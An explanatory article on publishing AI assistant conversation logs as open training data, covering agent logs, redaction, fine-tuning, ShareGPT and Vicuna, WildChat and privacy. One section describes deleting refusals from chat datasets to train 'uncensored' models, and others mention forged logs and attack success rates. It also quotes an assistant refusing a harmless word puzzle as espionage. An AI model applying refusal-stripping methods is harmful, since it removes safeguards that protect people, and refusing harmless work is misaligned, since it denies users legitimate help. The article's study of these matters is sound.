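# Crowdsourced release of AI assistant conversation logs as open training data

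## What a conversation log contains and how it becomes training data

In the crowdsourced release of conversation logs, people publish their own exchanges with AI assistants so that anyone can train a model on them. The practice began in 2023, when people shared links to their ChatGPT conversations and others gathered them into datasets. By 2026, programmers could use tools such as DataClaw to upload their whole history with a coding assistant in one command to the Hugging Face Hub, the website that hosts most open AI datasets and models.

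The companies that run assistants hold such records in bulk but seldom release them. Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with GitHub Copilot in 2026 and published only aggregate results, as Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLogs*. Volunteers who publish their own logs give outsiders data closer to what the companies have. They also publish whatever else the logs contain, which is a lot in the case of coding assistants.

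### What the file holds

A conversation log, or transcript, is a saved record of an exchange between a user and an AI assistant. The log of an ordinary chat contains the user's messages, the assistant's replies and a little metadata, such as the date and the name of the model.

An agent session is the log of an assistant that acts through tools. The assistant runs commands and opens and edits files, and the software around it returns the result of each action to the model as text so that the model can choose the next action. The log includes these actions and their results, even long output that the user may never have looked at.

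Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, log every session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) lists the contents of these logs as metadata, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, the text shown to the user, every tool call with its arguments, and every tool result. The logs are stored on the user's own machine, with one event per line. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's logs as plaintext and warns that they include anything that passes through a tool. If the agent reads a .env file, where programs commonly keep passwords and keys, those values go into the log. Claude Code deletes old logs after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Some users want to keep them. The developer Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of logs, called the deletion "nasty" and published a setting that postpones it by 274 years.

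Tool activity makes up most of the record. The 4,265 sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers averaged 9.2 user requests and 101.4 tool calls. A few very large sessions pull those averages up, but the median session still had 25 tool calls for a single request. The same imbalance appears in SWE-chat, a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) assembled from developers who had opted in to logging. In one release, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted 355,942 tool-use turns and 41,622 assistant responses, a ratio of more than eight to one.

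The model's reasoning is less open than the rest of the log. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for the reasoning in his own logs and found a 600-character signature but no text. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and keeps the key.

### An invented session

In an invented session, a developer at a small company asks a coding agent to find out why new customers cannot finish signing up. The agent opens the settings file, which contains the database password. It lists recent changes to the code, and the list includes the email address of the colleague who last edited the sign-up page. It then looks up a failed sign-up in the database and gets back a customer's name, home address and phone number. The cause seems to be a table left over from an older version of the product. The agent asks the developer for permission to delete the table.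 The developer says yes, and sign-up works again.

The developer typed perhaps two sentences. The rest of the file came from elsewhere, and several people have a claim on it.

| Part of the log | How it got there | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the approval | The developer typed them | The contributor's |
| The settings file with its password | The agent read a file | The employer's |
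| The source code | The agent read and edited it | The employer's |
| The colleague's email address | A command printed it | A third party's |
| The customer's record | A database query returned it | A third party's, in the employer's keeping |
| The agent's replies, commands and question | The model wrote them | The contributor's, with conditions set by the provider |

The contributor is the user who publishes or donates the log. A third party is someone who appears in the log but did not take part in the conversation or agree to its release. OpenAI's terms assign the output to the user, according to the copy in *Provision record* by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Yet OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid using that output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its services to build or train competitors. A user may therefore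 own the output and still lack the provider's permission to train competing models on it, which is the kind of use open datasets exist for.

### From the disk to other people's datasets

If the developer decides to publish, the sensible next step is redaction, which means removing or masking sensitive text before release. How much to remove is a trade-off between privacy and usefulness for training. Zhu and colleagues dropped all user messages and all tool text and kept only character counts, timings and similar measurements. Doing the same to the invented session would protect the customer completely, but the remaining data couldn't be used to teach a model to write code.

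Baumann and colleagues kept the text and ran two programs on it. The first recognises names, email addresses and phone numbers in user prompts and assistant responses, and the second removes credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account or system). The customer's record in the invented session arrived as a tool result, so the first program would not have scanned it. Encrypted reasoning is harder still to clean, because contributors can neither read nor redact it, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering secrets from it in published sessions.

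Hugging Face's documentation page *Agent Traces* gives a one-line command that copies the whole session folder into a dataset, but says the easiest method is to tell the agent to do the upload. The Hub accepts raw session files from the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi without conversion. The page warns that these files can include secrets, private code and personal data, and tells users to review them before uploading.

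Some logs become public without anyone uploading them. When developers run GitHub's cloud agents on a public project, GitHub displays every session on the project's page. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 of these sessions without asking anyone to opt in, and released them on Hugging Face under a licence that permits reuse. The developers chose to work in public, but probably few of them expected their sessions to become training data.

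Once a dataset is public, others copy, filter and merge it to make new datasets. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 found by searching GitHub for exported chat histories. A derivative dataset can also keep only one side of a conversation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took 200,000 user prompts from a cleaned copy of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier collection of chats, and used GPT-5-Chat to write new answers to them.

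Deleting the original dataset does not delete the copies. The employer can change the password so that the copied one no longer works, but the customer can't simply replace a home address in the same way.

### Fine-tuning on a transcript

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Call the model in training the student. Training software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a penalty known as the loss:

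L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is everything before the assistant's reply, including earlier turns and tool results. The reply consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, and q is the probability the student assigns to token yₜ given x and the earlier tokens in the reply. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, one assigned 0.1 adds 2.30, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.61. The software then adjusts the student's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total loss.

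This loss rewards the student for reproducing the assistant's next word and has no term for whether the reply was correct or safe. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses this loss as its baseline, adds that the student sees only positive examples, with no demonstrations of what to avoid.

In the invented session, the agent asks before deleting the table. Training on that moment makes the student somewhat more likely to ask in a similar situation, but the effect may be weak. Every token in the sum carries the same weight, so one question has little influence beside thousands of tokens of commands and code. Questions are also rare in real logs. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The agent may also have asked because its instructions required it, not because of the model's own habits. *Building Effective AI Coding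 Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints the standing instructions for one agent, which require it to get confirmation before dropping database tables. If a published log leaves out such instructions, the student is trained on the question without the rule that prompted it.

Chen and colleagues count only the assistant's tokens in the sum, so the password in the settings file belongs to x and the student is not trained to repeat it. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common fine-tuning tool, users training on whole conversations have to switch on a setting to count only the assistant's tokens. By default the tool counts every token, so the student is also trained to reproduce the password and the customer's address. Even with the setting on, a password that the agent copied into one of its own commands is part of y, so it is still counted.

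### Distillation, and what a log leaves out

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Fine-tuning a model on published logs is therefore distillation, with the assistant in the logs as the teacher.

Chi and colleagues distinguish white-box distillation, where the student has access to the teacher's probabilities or other internal states, from black-box distillation, where it has only the teacher's text. The distinction exists because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that just before the deletion the teacher gave 70% to a token that opens the question and 25% to a token that opens the delete command. The log records the question but not that the teacher came fairly close to deleting the table without asking.

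The mathematics makes the loss of information precise. White-box training commonly minimises the divergence between the teacher's distribution p and the student's q at each position, summing over every possible token v:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

With text alone, p is unknown, so the trainer has to assign probability 1 to the token that appeared and 0 to all others. The only term left is −log q(yₜ). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that black-box distillation of this kind is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

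How much this hurts the student's performance is less clear than it appears from the algebra. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small model averaged 15.63% across four sets of competition mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on fixed teacher text brought it to 17.29%, while a method that used the teacher's probabilities to correct the student's own attempts reached 32.82%. Another method in the same comparison reached 45.87% with teacher text only, by grading the student's attempts against a rubric, so a large gain did not require the probabilities. Training on a static file of logs seems to work poorly at least partly because it provides no feedback on the student's own mistakes.

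*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) distinguishes the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, from its phrasing and tone, and points out that a student trained on the text learns both at once. Chi and colleagues' fine-tuned student picked up more of the teacher's phrasing than a student trained by their own method, as measured by shared short word sequences, but it scored worse.

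### Refusals and attack success rate

A refusal is a reply in which an assistant declines a request it judges harmful. In a log it is one more assistant reply, and the training loss is computed on it the same way as on any other reply. Researchers therefore have to test whether a student model still refuses after fine-tuning. They send it a set of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, which is the percentage of those requests it complies with, so a lower rate is safer.

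Deciding what counts as complying is harder than the arithmetic. One old method counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of a list of stock phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not", so a detailed harmful answer containing the word "never" counts as a refusal. The opposite error is to count every reply that lacks a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to a criminal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for measuring refusal and usefulness separately.

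The requests themselves can be faulty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined ten supposedly harmful prompts from one category of a published test set and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A rate of 20% in one study and 40% in another may therefore be weak evidence of which model is safer. Running the same test on the same model before and after fine-tuning gives much better evidence.

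### Four questions for any collection

The invented session leaves open four questions that apply to every real collection of logs. The first is who agreed to the release. The developer did, but the colleague and the customer never heard of it, and the employer may have forbidden it. The second is what leaked, and whether it still worked or still identified someone when strangers downloaded it. The third is who could manipulate the data, since a session file is plain text and anyone with an editor can write one in which the agent deletes the table without asking. The fourth is whether the trained model learned to check before destroying something or only to sound like an assistant that does.

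## ShareGPT and Vicuna: public links turned into a training set

ShareGPT was a free browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web page with its own address. Two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, released it in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's launch. Until then, most people had shared chats by posting screenshots. The extension was used more than 4,500 times in its first few days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. By the following spring, researchers had used tens of thousands of these pages to train a chatbot called Vicuna.

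### What the developers told users

The extension's Chrome Web Store listing described it as an easy way to share permanent links "with your friends". The developers used the same phrase to describe the project on GitHub. The project's front page there (the README), a copy of which was kept by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, also invited visitors to browse other people's chats on an Explore page, save their favourites and leave comments. Anyone who read the README had good reason to expect that strangers would read shared chats, but nothing in it concerned AI training.

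Further down, the README explained how to read the database automatically, though probably few people who clicked a share button ever read that part. A program could request conversations in batches of 50, sorted by date or number of views, or search them by title. Each entry included a title, which was the first thing the user had typed, a small copy of the user's profile picture, and an identifier, which was enough to construct the address of the full conversation. A short script could therefore work through the whole collection.

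### Training Vicuna

The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from UC Berkeley and four other universities, collected about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations through what it called "public APIs". The team used them to train LLaMA, a Meta language model that could continue a text but had not been trained as an assistant. It announced the resulting model, Vicuna, on 30 March 2023. The main version had 13 billion parameters.

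The team converted the web pages back to formatted plain text, removed some conversations it considered inappropriate or low-quality, and split long ones into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. It then fine-tuned LLaMA on these conversations, computing the loss only on the chatbot's replies.

Training took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300 on discounted cloud machines, which the provider can take back at short notice. Without the discount, it would have cost around $1,000. The Stanford group that made Alpaca, an earlier chatbot also based on LLaMA, had spent $500 on generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and another $100 on training. The Vicuna Team gave no cost for its data, which ShareGPT's users had already produced.

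A former Google researcher alleged that the team building Bard, Google's chatbot, relied heavily on ShareGPT. Google denied that Bard was trained on any ShareGPT or ChatGPT data, but its spokesman would not say whether the company had ever used such data, BGR reported.

### GPT-4 as the judge

The Vicuna Team announced that its model had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but in an asterisked note it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

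The team had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, write ten test questions in each of eight categories, including role-play, coding and mathematics, and collected answers from five chatbots. GPT-4 also scored the answers, comparing Vicuna's with one rival's at a time and giving each a score out of 10, for a maximum total of 800.

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
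| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The headline figure of 92% comes from the last row, where Vicuna scored 638 and ChatGPT 693. But Vicuna's total for the same 80 questions ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 compared them with. That 66-point spread is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. The percentage is also a poor measure of ability. LLaMA, which had no training as an assistant, got 74% of Vicuna's total, so a model can score far above zero while being nearly useless as a chatbot. The Vicuna team also found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

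Vicuna did less well in a question-by-question count, where GPT-4 rated its answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. That is still a remarkable result for $300, if GPT-4's ratings reflected the quality of the answers and not just their presentation.

### What the imitations learned

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Their main dataset started with about 90,000 ShareGPT conversations, and about 50,000 were left after they removed duplicates and non-English conversations. They added ChatGPT's answers from a research collection and two Discord servers.

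In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the broad mix of chats, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models did not improve on the coding or general knowledge tests either.

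Training did change the form of the answers. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also produced a list 13% of the time before the training and 81% of the time after training on the largest amount of data. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. This damages the Vicuna evaluation more than the arithmetic above, because it suggests that GPT-4 favored the qualities imitation teaches best. ChatGPT's outputs can teach other things too. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, its score rose to 27. The broad sample of chats hadn't taught this skill because it contained too little of any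 one thing.

The paper also contains an early result on safety. Gudibande and colleagues ran their models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to test whether a model will continue them offensively, and scored the output with an automatic toxicity detector. The imitation models were significantly less toxic than plain LLaMA, and became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that the models had learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. They considered this useful in practice because a developer with a strong base model could gain some of the benefit of OpenAI's expensive safety work by copying ChatGPT's replies.

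This has some merit, since LLaMA did not tend to decline requests and must have learned to do so from the chats. But toxicity detectors look for offensive language, so a polite guide to making a weapon could pass as harmless. Gudibande and colleagues did not report an attack success rate, so their experiment does not show how often the imitations would have refused a harmful request. The Vicuna Team said its own model had not had enough work to guarantee safety, and the team screened what people typed into the public demo.

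### The copies, and a version without refusals

The Vicuna Team had no plan to release its dataset. By 12 April 2023, less than two weeks after the announcement, an anonymous account on Hugging Face had posted a dataset named ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered. Another user, noznarb, later uploaded a copy, also named *ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered*, with scripts for classifying, cleaning and deduplicating the conversations. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes another collection, which grew from 52,000 to 90,000 conversations. Its makers scraped them through ShareGPT's API "before it was shut down".

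It is hard to establish exactly when ShareGPT disabled bulk reading through its interface. The interface was open when the Vicuna Team collected its data, in or before March 2023. By early 2024, the README carried a notice that bulk reading was disabled. The stated reason was excess traffic, not users' privacy. According to a later copy of the README at Ecosyste.ms, the developer stopped maintaining ShareGPT in 2024 and ended all programmatic access.

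By then, closing the source had little effect on the data's use. vLLM, a program for running language models, includes code for loading the dataset, according to a user's question in the forum thread *ShareGPT implementation*. The Hugging Face user AnSungJae3489 also kept the name, announcing ShareGPT-X, with 92,000 conversations, as an update of the original.

Anyone with a copy of the dataset can also edit it. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the developer Eric Hartford explained how to edit the data to train a model that complies with requests. He wrote that models such as Vicuna refuse some requests because their training data contains ChatGPT's refusals, from which they learn when to refuse and how to word it. His remedy was to delete as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible and repeat the original training on the rest.

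Hartford demonstrated the method on WizardLM, another dataset of ChatGPT-style instructions and answers. He filtered it with a script adapted from one that others had written to "uncensor" Vicuna, and confusingly called the result "unfiltered". He then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on it, following the published recipe as closely as he could. Training took roughly 26 hours on four GPUs.

One of the refusals Hartford quotes shows why people wanted this. A user posed a word puzzle in which a spy hides the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The assistant declined, saying it could not help with espionage. Hartford also argued that novelists need villains, that different cultures should be able to choose different values, and that software on his own computer should do what he tells it. His most technical argument was that people who want to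 add their own safety rules need to start from a model without OpenAI's rules. He accepted that public chatbots should resist requests for bomb-making instructions.

A reader replied under Hartford's post that refusals are fairly easy to spot but biased answers are not, and asked whether deleting biased answers would introduce the editor's own bias. The objection holds because the post gives no rule for recognising a biased answer.

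Hartford's demonstration is suggestive but weak evidence. He had nearly ideal material for an experiment, with the same base model and the same recipe, with or without the refusals. But the only test in his post is a request for obscene insults. He reports that the edited model is "much more compliant" than ChatGPT but gives no rates for either. The mechanism is still convincing, because LLaMA had no other source of refusals.

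Together with the toxicity result, this makes it likely that whoever edits the logs can largely decide whether a model built on a plain base model inherits the teacher's caution. The Vicuna Team deleted conversations it found inappropriate and Hartford deleted refusals, both through ordinary text cleaning. Later assistants are often built on models that already refuse requests, which makes the effect of editing the logs harder to predict. Later fine-tuning experiments address that case.

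### Shared chats in search results

OpenAI eventually added a share button to ChatGPT, so people no longer needed an extension. On 26 April 2025, OpenAI still told users on its help page that shared links were "intended for direct sharing between individuals" and that search engines did not index them. Two days later, it told them there that they could choose to allow indexing. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reproduces both versions of the page. The option to allow indexing was a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", in the same window as the link.

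At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company reported that almost 4,500 ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google's results, some of them about mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, stressed in a statement printed by Search Engine Land that users had to tick the box themselves, but conceded that the feature gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident.

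The number of exposed chats turned out to be much larger. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, one researcher had scraped nearly 100,000, including discussions of confidential contracts and what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements. After the pages were removed from Google, copies remained in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 conversations there. In one, a user in an Arabic-speaking country had asked for a story attacking the president, and details in the chat could have identified the user. Mark Graham, who directs the archive's Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that he would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude the links, but that the company had not made one.

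All of these users had clicked a button to share something, and those whose chats appeared in search engines had apparently ticked a second box. Many still did not understand who would be able to read what they shared. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, treated the episode as a failure of design. The episode also makes it harder to infer from a click that a user made an informed decision, and researchers who collect public links depend on that inference.

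### ShareChat

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues released 142,808 conversations in *ShareChat* (December 2025), taken from public share links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They found the links in the Internet Archive, the same archive that had worried journalists in August, by searching for addresses that fit a pattern, such as those beginning with chatgpt.com/share. An automated browser then opened the pages and copied the conversations.

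Yan and colleagues were much more careful than the people who scraped ShareGPT. A university ethics board approved their work. They ran software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, then used a language model to check the result. Their licence limits the data to non-commercial research and forbids attempts to identify people. Removing personal details helps less with a chat like the one about the president, where the clues to the author's identity are in what they discuss.

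They defend the collection by noting that users "voluntarily generated and shared" the links and that no one bypassed a login. However, the ChatGPT portion runs from May 2023 to August 2025, and for at least part of that time OpenAI told users that the links were for sharing between individuals.

This defence is also in some tension with the scientific case for the dataset. Yan and colleagues argue that people who know researchers are watching may behave differently, and that links shared after the fact avoid this problem. This is a real advantage, but it exists because the users did not expect researchers to collect their chats, which makes it hard to say that they agreed to this.

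Collecting shared links biases the data because people choose which chats to share. An OpenAI moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, against 6.05% in WildChat, a collection whose users agreed to logging before they began. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to self-selection. A training set built from shared links therefore contains fewer of the objectionable exchanges in which an assistant might have had to refuse.

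Others soon reused the collection. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a release of 129,584 ShareChat conversations to study how users scrutinise answers. A larger successor, *sharetrawl*, held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026 and was growing every week. Its maintainers search code repositories, web archives, Reddit, Bluesky and other forums. They keep most harmful material so that researchers can study it, but they screen out child-safety material and approve each access request by hand.

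*Sharetrawl* also handles deletion better than the ShareGPT copies did. To have a conversation removed, a person can post its link on the dataset's page. The maintainers delete the conversation at the next weekly update, erase the older versions that contained it, and require people who downloaded the data to delete it when notified. But people first have to learn that the dataset exists and find their own chat in it, and many who sent a link to a friend in 2024 have presumably forgotten it.

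### Whether a public link is fair to collect

One argument for collecting these links is that users chose to create them. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) says that people who used ShareGPT "willingly consented to the collection and sharing of their interactions". *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, makes the weaker claim that they "opted to share" their conversations. Anyone could also open and save the pages without a password. Public collections let outsiders study exchanges that would otherwise be available only to the companies that run the chatbots.

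Critics can accept all of this and still object that people agreed only to let others read their conversations. A dataset keeps a conversation after its author has taken the page down, and a company may train on it to build a product. The ShareGPT listing mentioned sharing with friends. OpenAI's wording remained similar in June 2026, when its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* described the links as a way to share with "friends, colleagues, and collaborators". By December, OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warned more bluntly that keeping a link out of search engines does not make it private, and that deleting it does not remove a conversation another person has saved. Even that warning is about people who receive a link, and a user could read it carefully without thinking of a training set.

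Collecting conversations is easier to justify for ShareGPT than for ChatGPT's own links. ShareGPT had a page for browsing strangers' conversations, so its users could have known that they were publishing to the world. OpenAI assured people who shared ChatGPT links in 2024 that the links would not appear in search results. In both cases, "willingly consented to the collection" is an overstatement, because users agreed to let others read their conversations and the collectors inferred consent to collection from that. WildChat's makers instead offered users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to share the logs.

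## WildChat: logs collected with the user's consent

WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to publication before they typed anything. Researchers from Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, began collecting it on 9 April 2023, ten days after the announcement of Vicuna. They ran a free chatbot on OpenAI's models, and the high cost forced them to suspend the GPT-4 version for several months in 2023.

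### The two consent screens

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two public chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement on data collection, use and sharing. The agreement allowed the team to record what visitors typed, the model's replies, and technical details about their device and connection. The team could use these records to do research, improve the service or develop products. It could also publish them, share them with third parties, and keep them for as long as necessary.

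Before the chat opened, visitors then had to consent a second time by clicking OK in a pop-up that read, "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared."

This was far clearer than ShareGPT's offer to share links with friends. Someone who skipped the agreement and read only the pop-up still knew that strangers might see the conversation. But the terms, as Zhao and colleagues summarise them, do not mention training AI models, although research and product development could easily include it. Anyone who wanted free GPT-4 also had to accept the release of all their conversations, and some people probably clicked through both screens.

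### Names, addresses and hashes

Before release, the team removed the names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses it found in the conversations. It searched in ten languages, using Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal information, along with name-recognition software and its own rules.

The team had also recorded each user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It used the address to look up the user's country and state, then replaced it with a hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the address but is always the same for a given address. Readers of the dataset can therefore see which conversations came from the same address. The release also includes request headers, which give the user's browser version and preferred languages.

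Zhao and colleagues warn that researchers could use the hashes and headers to link one user's conversations. They had done something similar themselves when they used IP addresses, headers and the text of earlier messages to join 2.7 million separately stored exchanges into about a million conversations. They noticed that users' IP addresses sometimes changed during a conversation but their headers rarely did.

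A user might ask for help with a CV in March, ask about an embarrassing symptom in June and request an erotic story in October. The last two conversations might be anonymous on their own, but if all three are linked, the CV could identify who wrote them. Hashing addresses and limiting location to the state do not remove what people reveal in the conversation itself, so Zhao and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that these steps make it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual.

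### Size, growth and toxic content

The first full release contained about a million conversations, collected from 204,736 IP addresses up to the end of April 2024. English accounted for 53% of the turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for help with writing, much of it creative, and 7% were about code. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) used more than 500,000 of the English conversations to study whether readers now generate their own fiction.

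Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors on WildChat, and at least one of them flagged 10.5% of user turns and 6.6% of the chatbot's. Both flagged only 3.7% of user turns, but when the team checked turns that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so 10.5% is probably closer to the true rate for users. OpenAI's detector flagged about 6% of user turns in WildChat, compared with 0.16% in ShareGPT. Of the WildChat user turns it flagged, 88.5% were sexual.

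Ai2 suggests on the project's website that anonymity encouraged conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration. *Trust No Bot* adds another possible reason: people who feared a ban from OpenAI could send forbidden requests through WildChat's connection instead of their own.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that the public version has 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users in 76 languages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the maintainers produced it by removing 1.54 million toxic conversations from a fuller version. That is almost a third of all conversations, which is not comparable with the 10.5% of turns.

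Much of the growth may not come from people chatting. About 330,000 of the 3.2 million public conversations are duplicates. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic later in the period, so it excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted over 2.6 million users in the fuller version, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. Linking conversations by hash reveals nothing extra about these users, but it could reveal a great deal about the 837 who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Yan and colleagues' worry about users who know they are being watched applies to WildChat too, but the amount of toxic content suggests that many were not inhibited.

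### Other ways of asking

LMSYS-Chat-1M is the dataset most similar to WildChat. Members of the Vicuna group collected its conversations from April to August 2023 through a free website that offered 25 models and, like WildChat's, required no registration. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) say in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. They released a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. Where they detected personal information, they tried to remove the whole conversation, not just the name or number. They kept unsafe conversations for safety research.

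PIPPA's conversations came from role-play fans who used Character.AI, a website where people chat with invented characters. They extracted their chats with a browser script and uploaded them to PygmalionAI, a community group that trains open role-play models. Gosling and Dale (2023) explain in *PIPPA* that contributors could let the group train on their chats but keep them out of the public release. WildChat's terms combined these two decisions, although a person may reasonably agree to training but not to publication. The public part of PIPPA has nearly 26,000 conversations. The group redacted personal information as well as it could but did not check every log.

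ShareLM gives users the most control after a conversation has taken place. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records chats on several websites. A banner shows the user that recording is on and has a button to stop sharing. Each conversation stays on the user's computer for 24 hours, and the user can delete it before the extension uploads it. Software on the server then removes names, addresses and phone numbers. The extension does not collect IP addresses. It gives each user a random ID, which they can later enter in a form to have their conversations removed.

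ShareLM's terms are unusually frank. They warn that a conversation's content may identify its author, and that somebody has very likely saved an old copy by the time a user asks for removal. The extension's weak point is that it shares by default, so a user who forgets about it for a day publishes that day's chats. The team also merged WildChat and other datasets into its collection, which had grown to over 2.3 million conversations, so a conversation deleted from WildChat would also have to be deleted there.

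OpenAssistant avoided most of these problems by having volunteers write conversations instead of collecting ordinary chats. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, recruited over 13,000 volunteers who knew they were writing for a public dataset. The volunteers wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, made up of the user's messages and nearly all of the assistant's replies. They could label a message as containing personal information for human moderators to review.

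Consent was strongest when volunteers wrote questions for a dataset. These volunteers also had little reason to paste in a work email or a medical history. Because their questions were invented, the data is weaker evidence of how people use assistants. Logs of natural use are valuable because users are thinking about their own problems, but that also makes users likely to forget that others will read the chat.

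### What users disclosed anyway

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues measured this for *Trust No Bot* using 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, with no more than one per hashed IP address so that heavy users would not dominate. GPT-4 assigned each conversation to one or more tasks, such as translation or story writing. The researchers checked 20 conversations per task by hand, found that GPT-4 was right 89% of the time on average, and dropped three tasks with poor accuracy. They then ran a commercial Microsoft detector for personal information over the text.

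The detector flagged personal information in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's makers had already removed what Presidio could find. The rate was 48% for translation and 16% for code editing. People who want a letter translated or a program fixed tend to paste in the full text, including details they may not have noticed.

The 70% figure overstates the danger because most of the detections were names of people and organisations, and many of the names belonged to characters in stories. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Some of the rarer finds were more serious. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a real passport number, and the strings that the detector labelled as bank account numbers were mostly access tokens for online services. A 2026 scan later found keys in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

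Ordinary detectors, which search for names and numbers, also miss sensitive subjects such as drug use or sexual preferences. GPT-4 marked almost 15% of the conversations as touching on such a subject. In one, a user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and the detector found nothing in the message.

Mireshghallah and colleagues could not tell whether users thought they were talking to a tool, to OpenAI or to the researchers collecting the data. The consent screens therefore show that users agreed to publication, but not that they still had it in mind an hour later.

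Journalists also shared other people's private information in their chats. Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Story*, searched an early version of WildChat for conversations with many kinds of personal information and found reporters from two small news agencies asking the chatbot to write articles. They searched the agencies' websites for similar text and matched the logs to 111 published articles. One reporter had pasted in a complete WhatsApp conversation with a source, including the source's phone number and details of their children's health.

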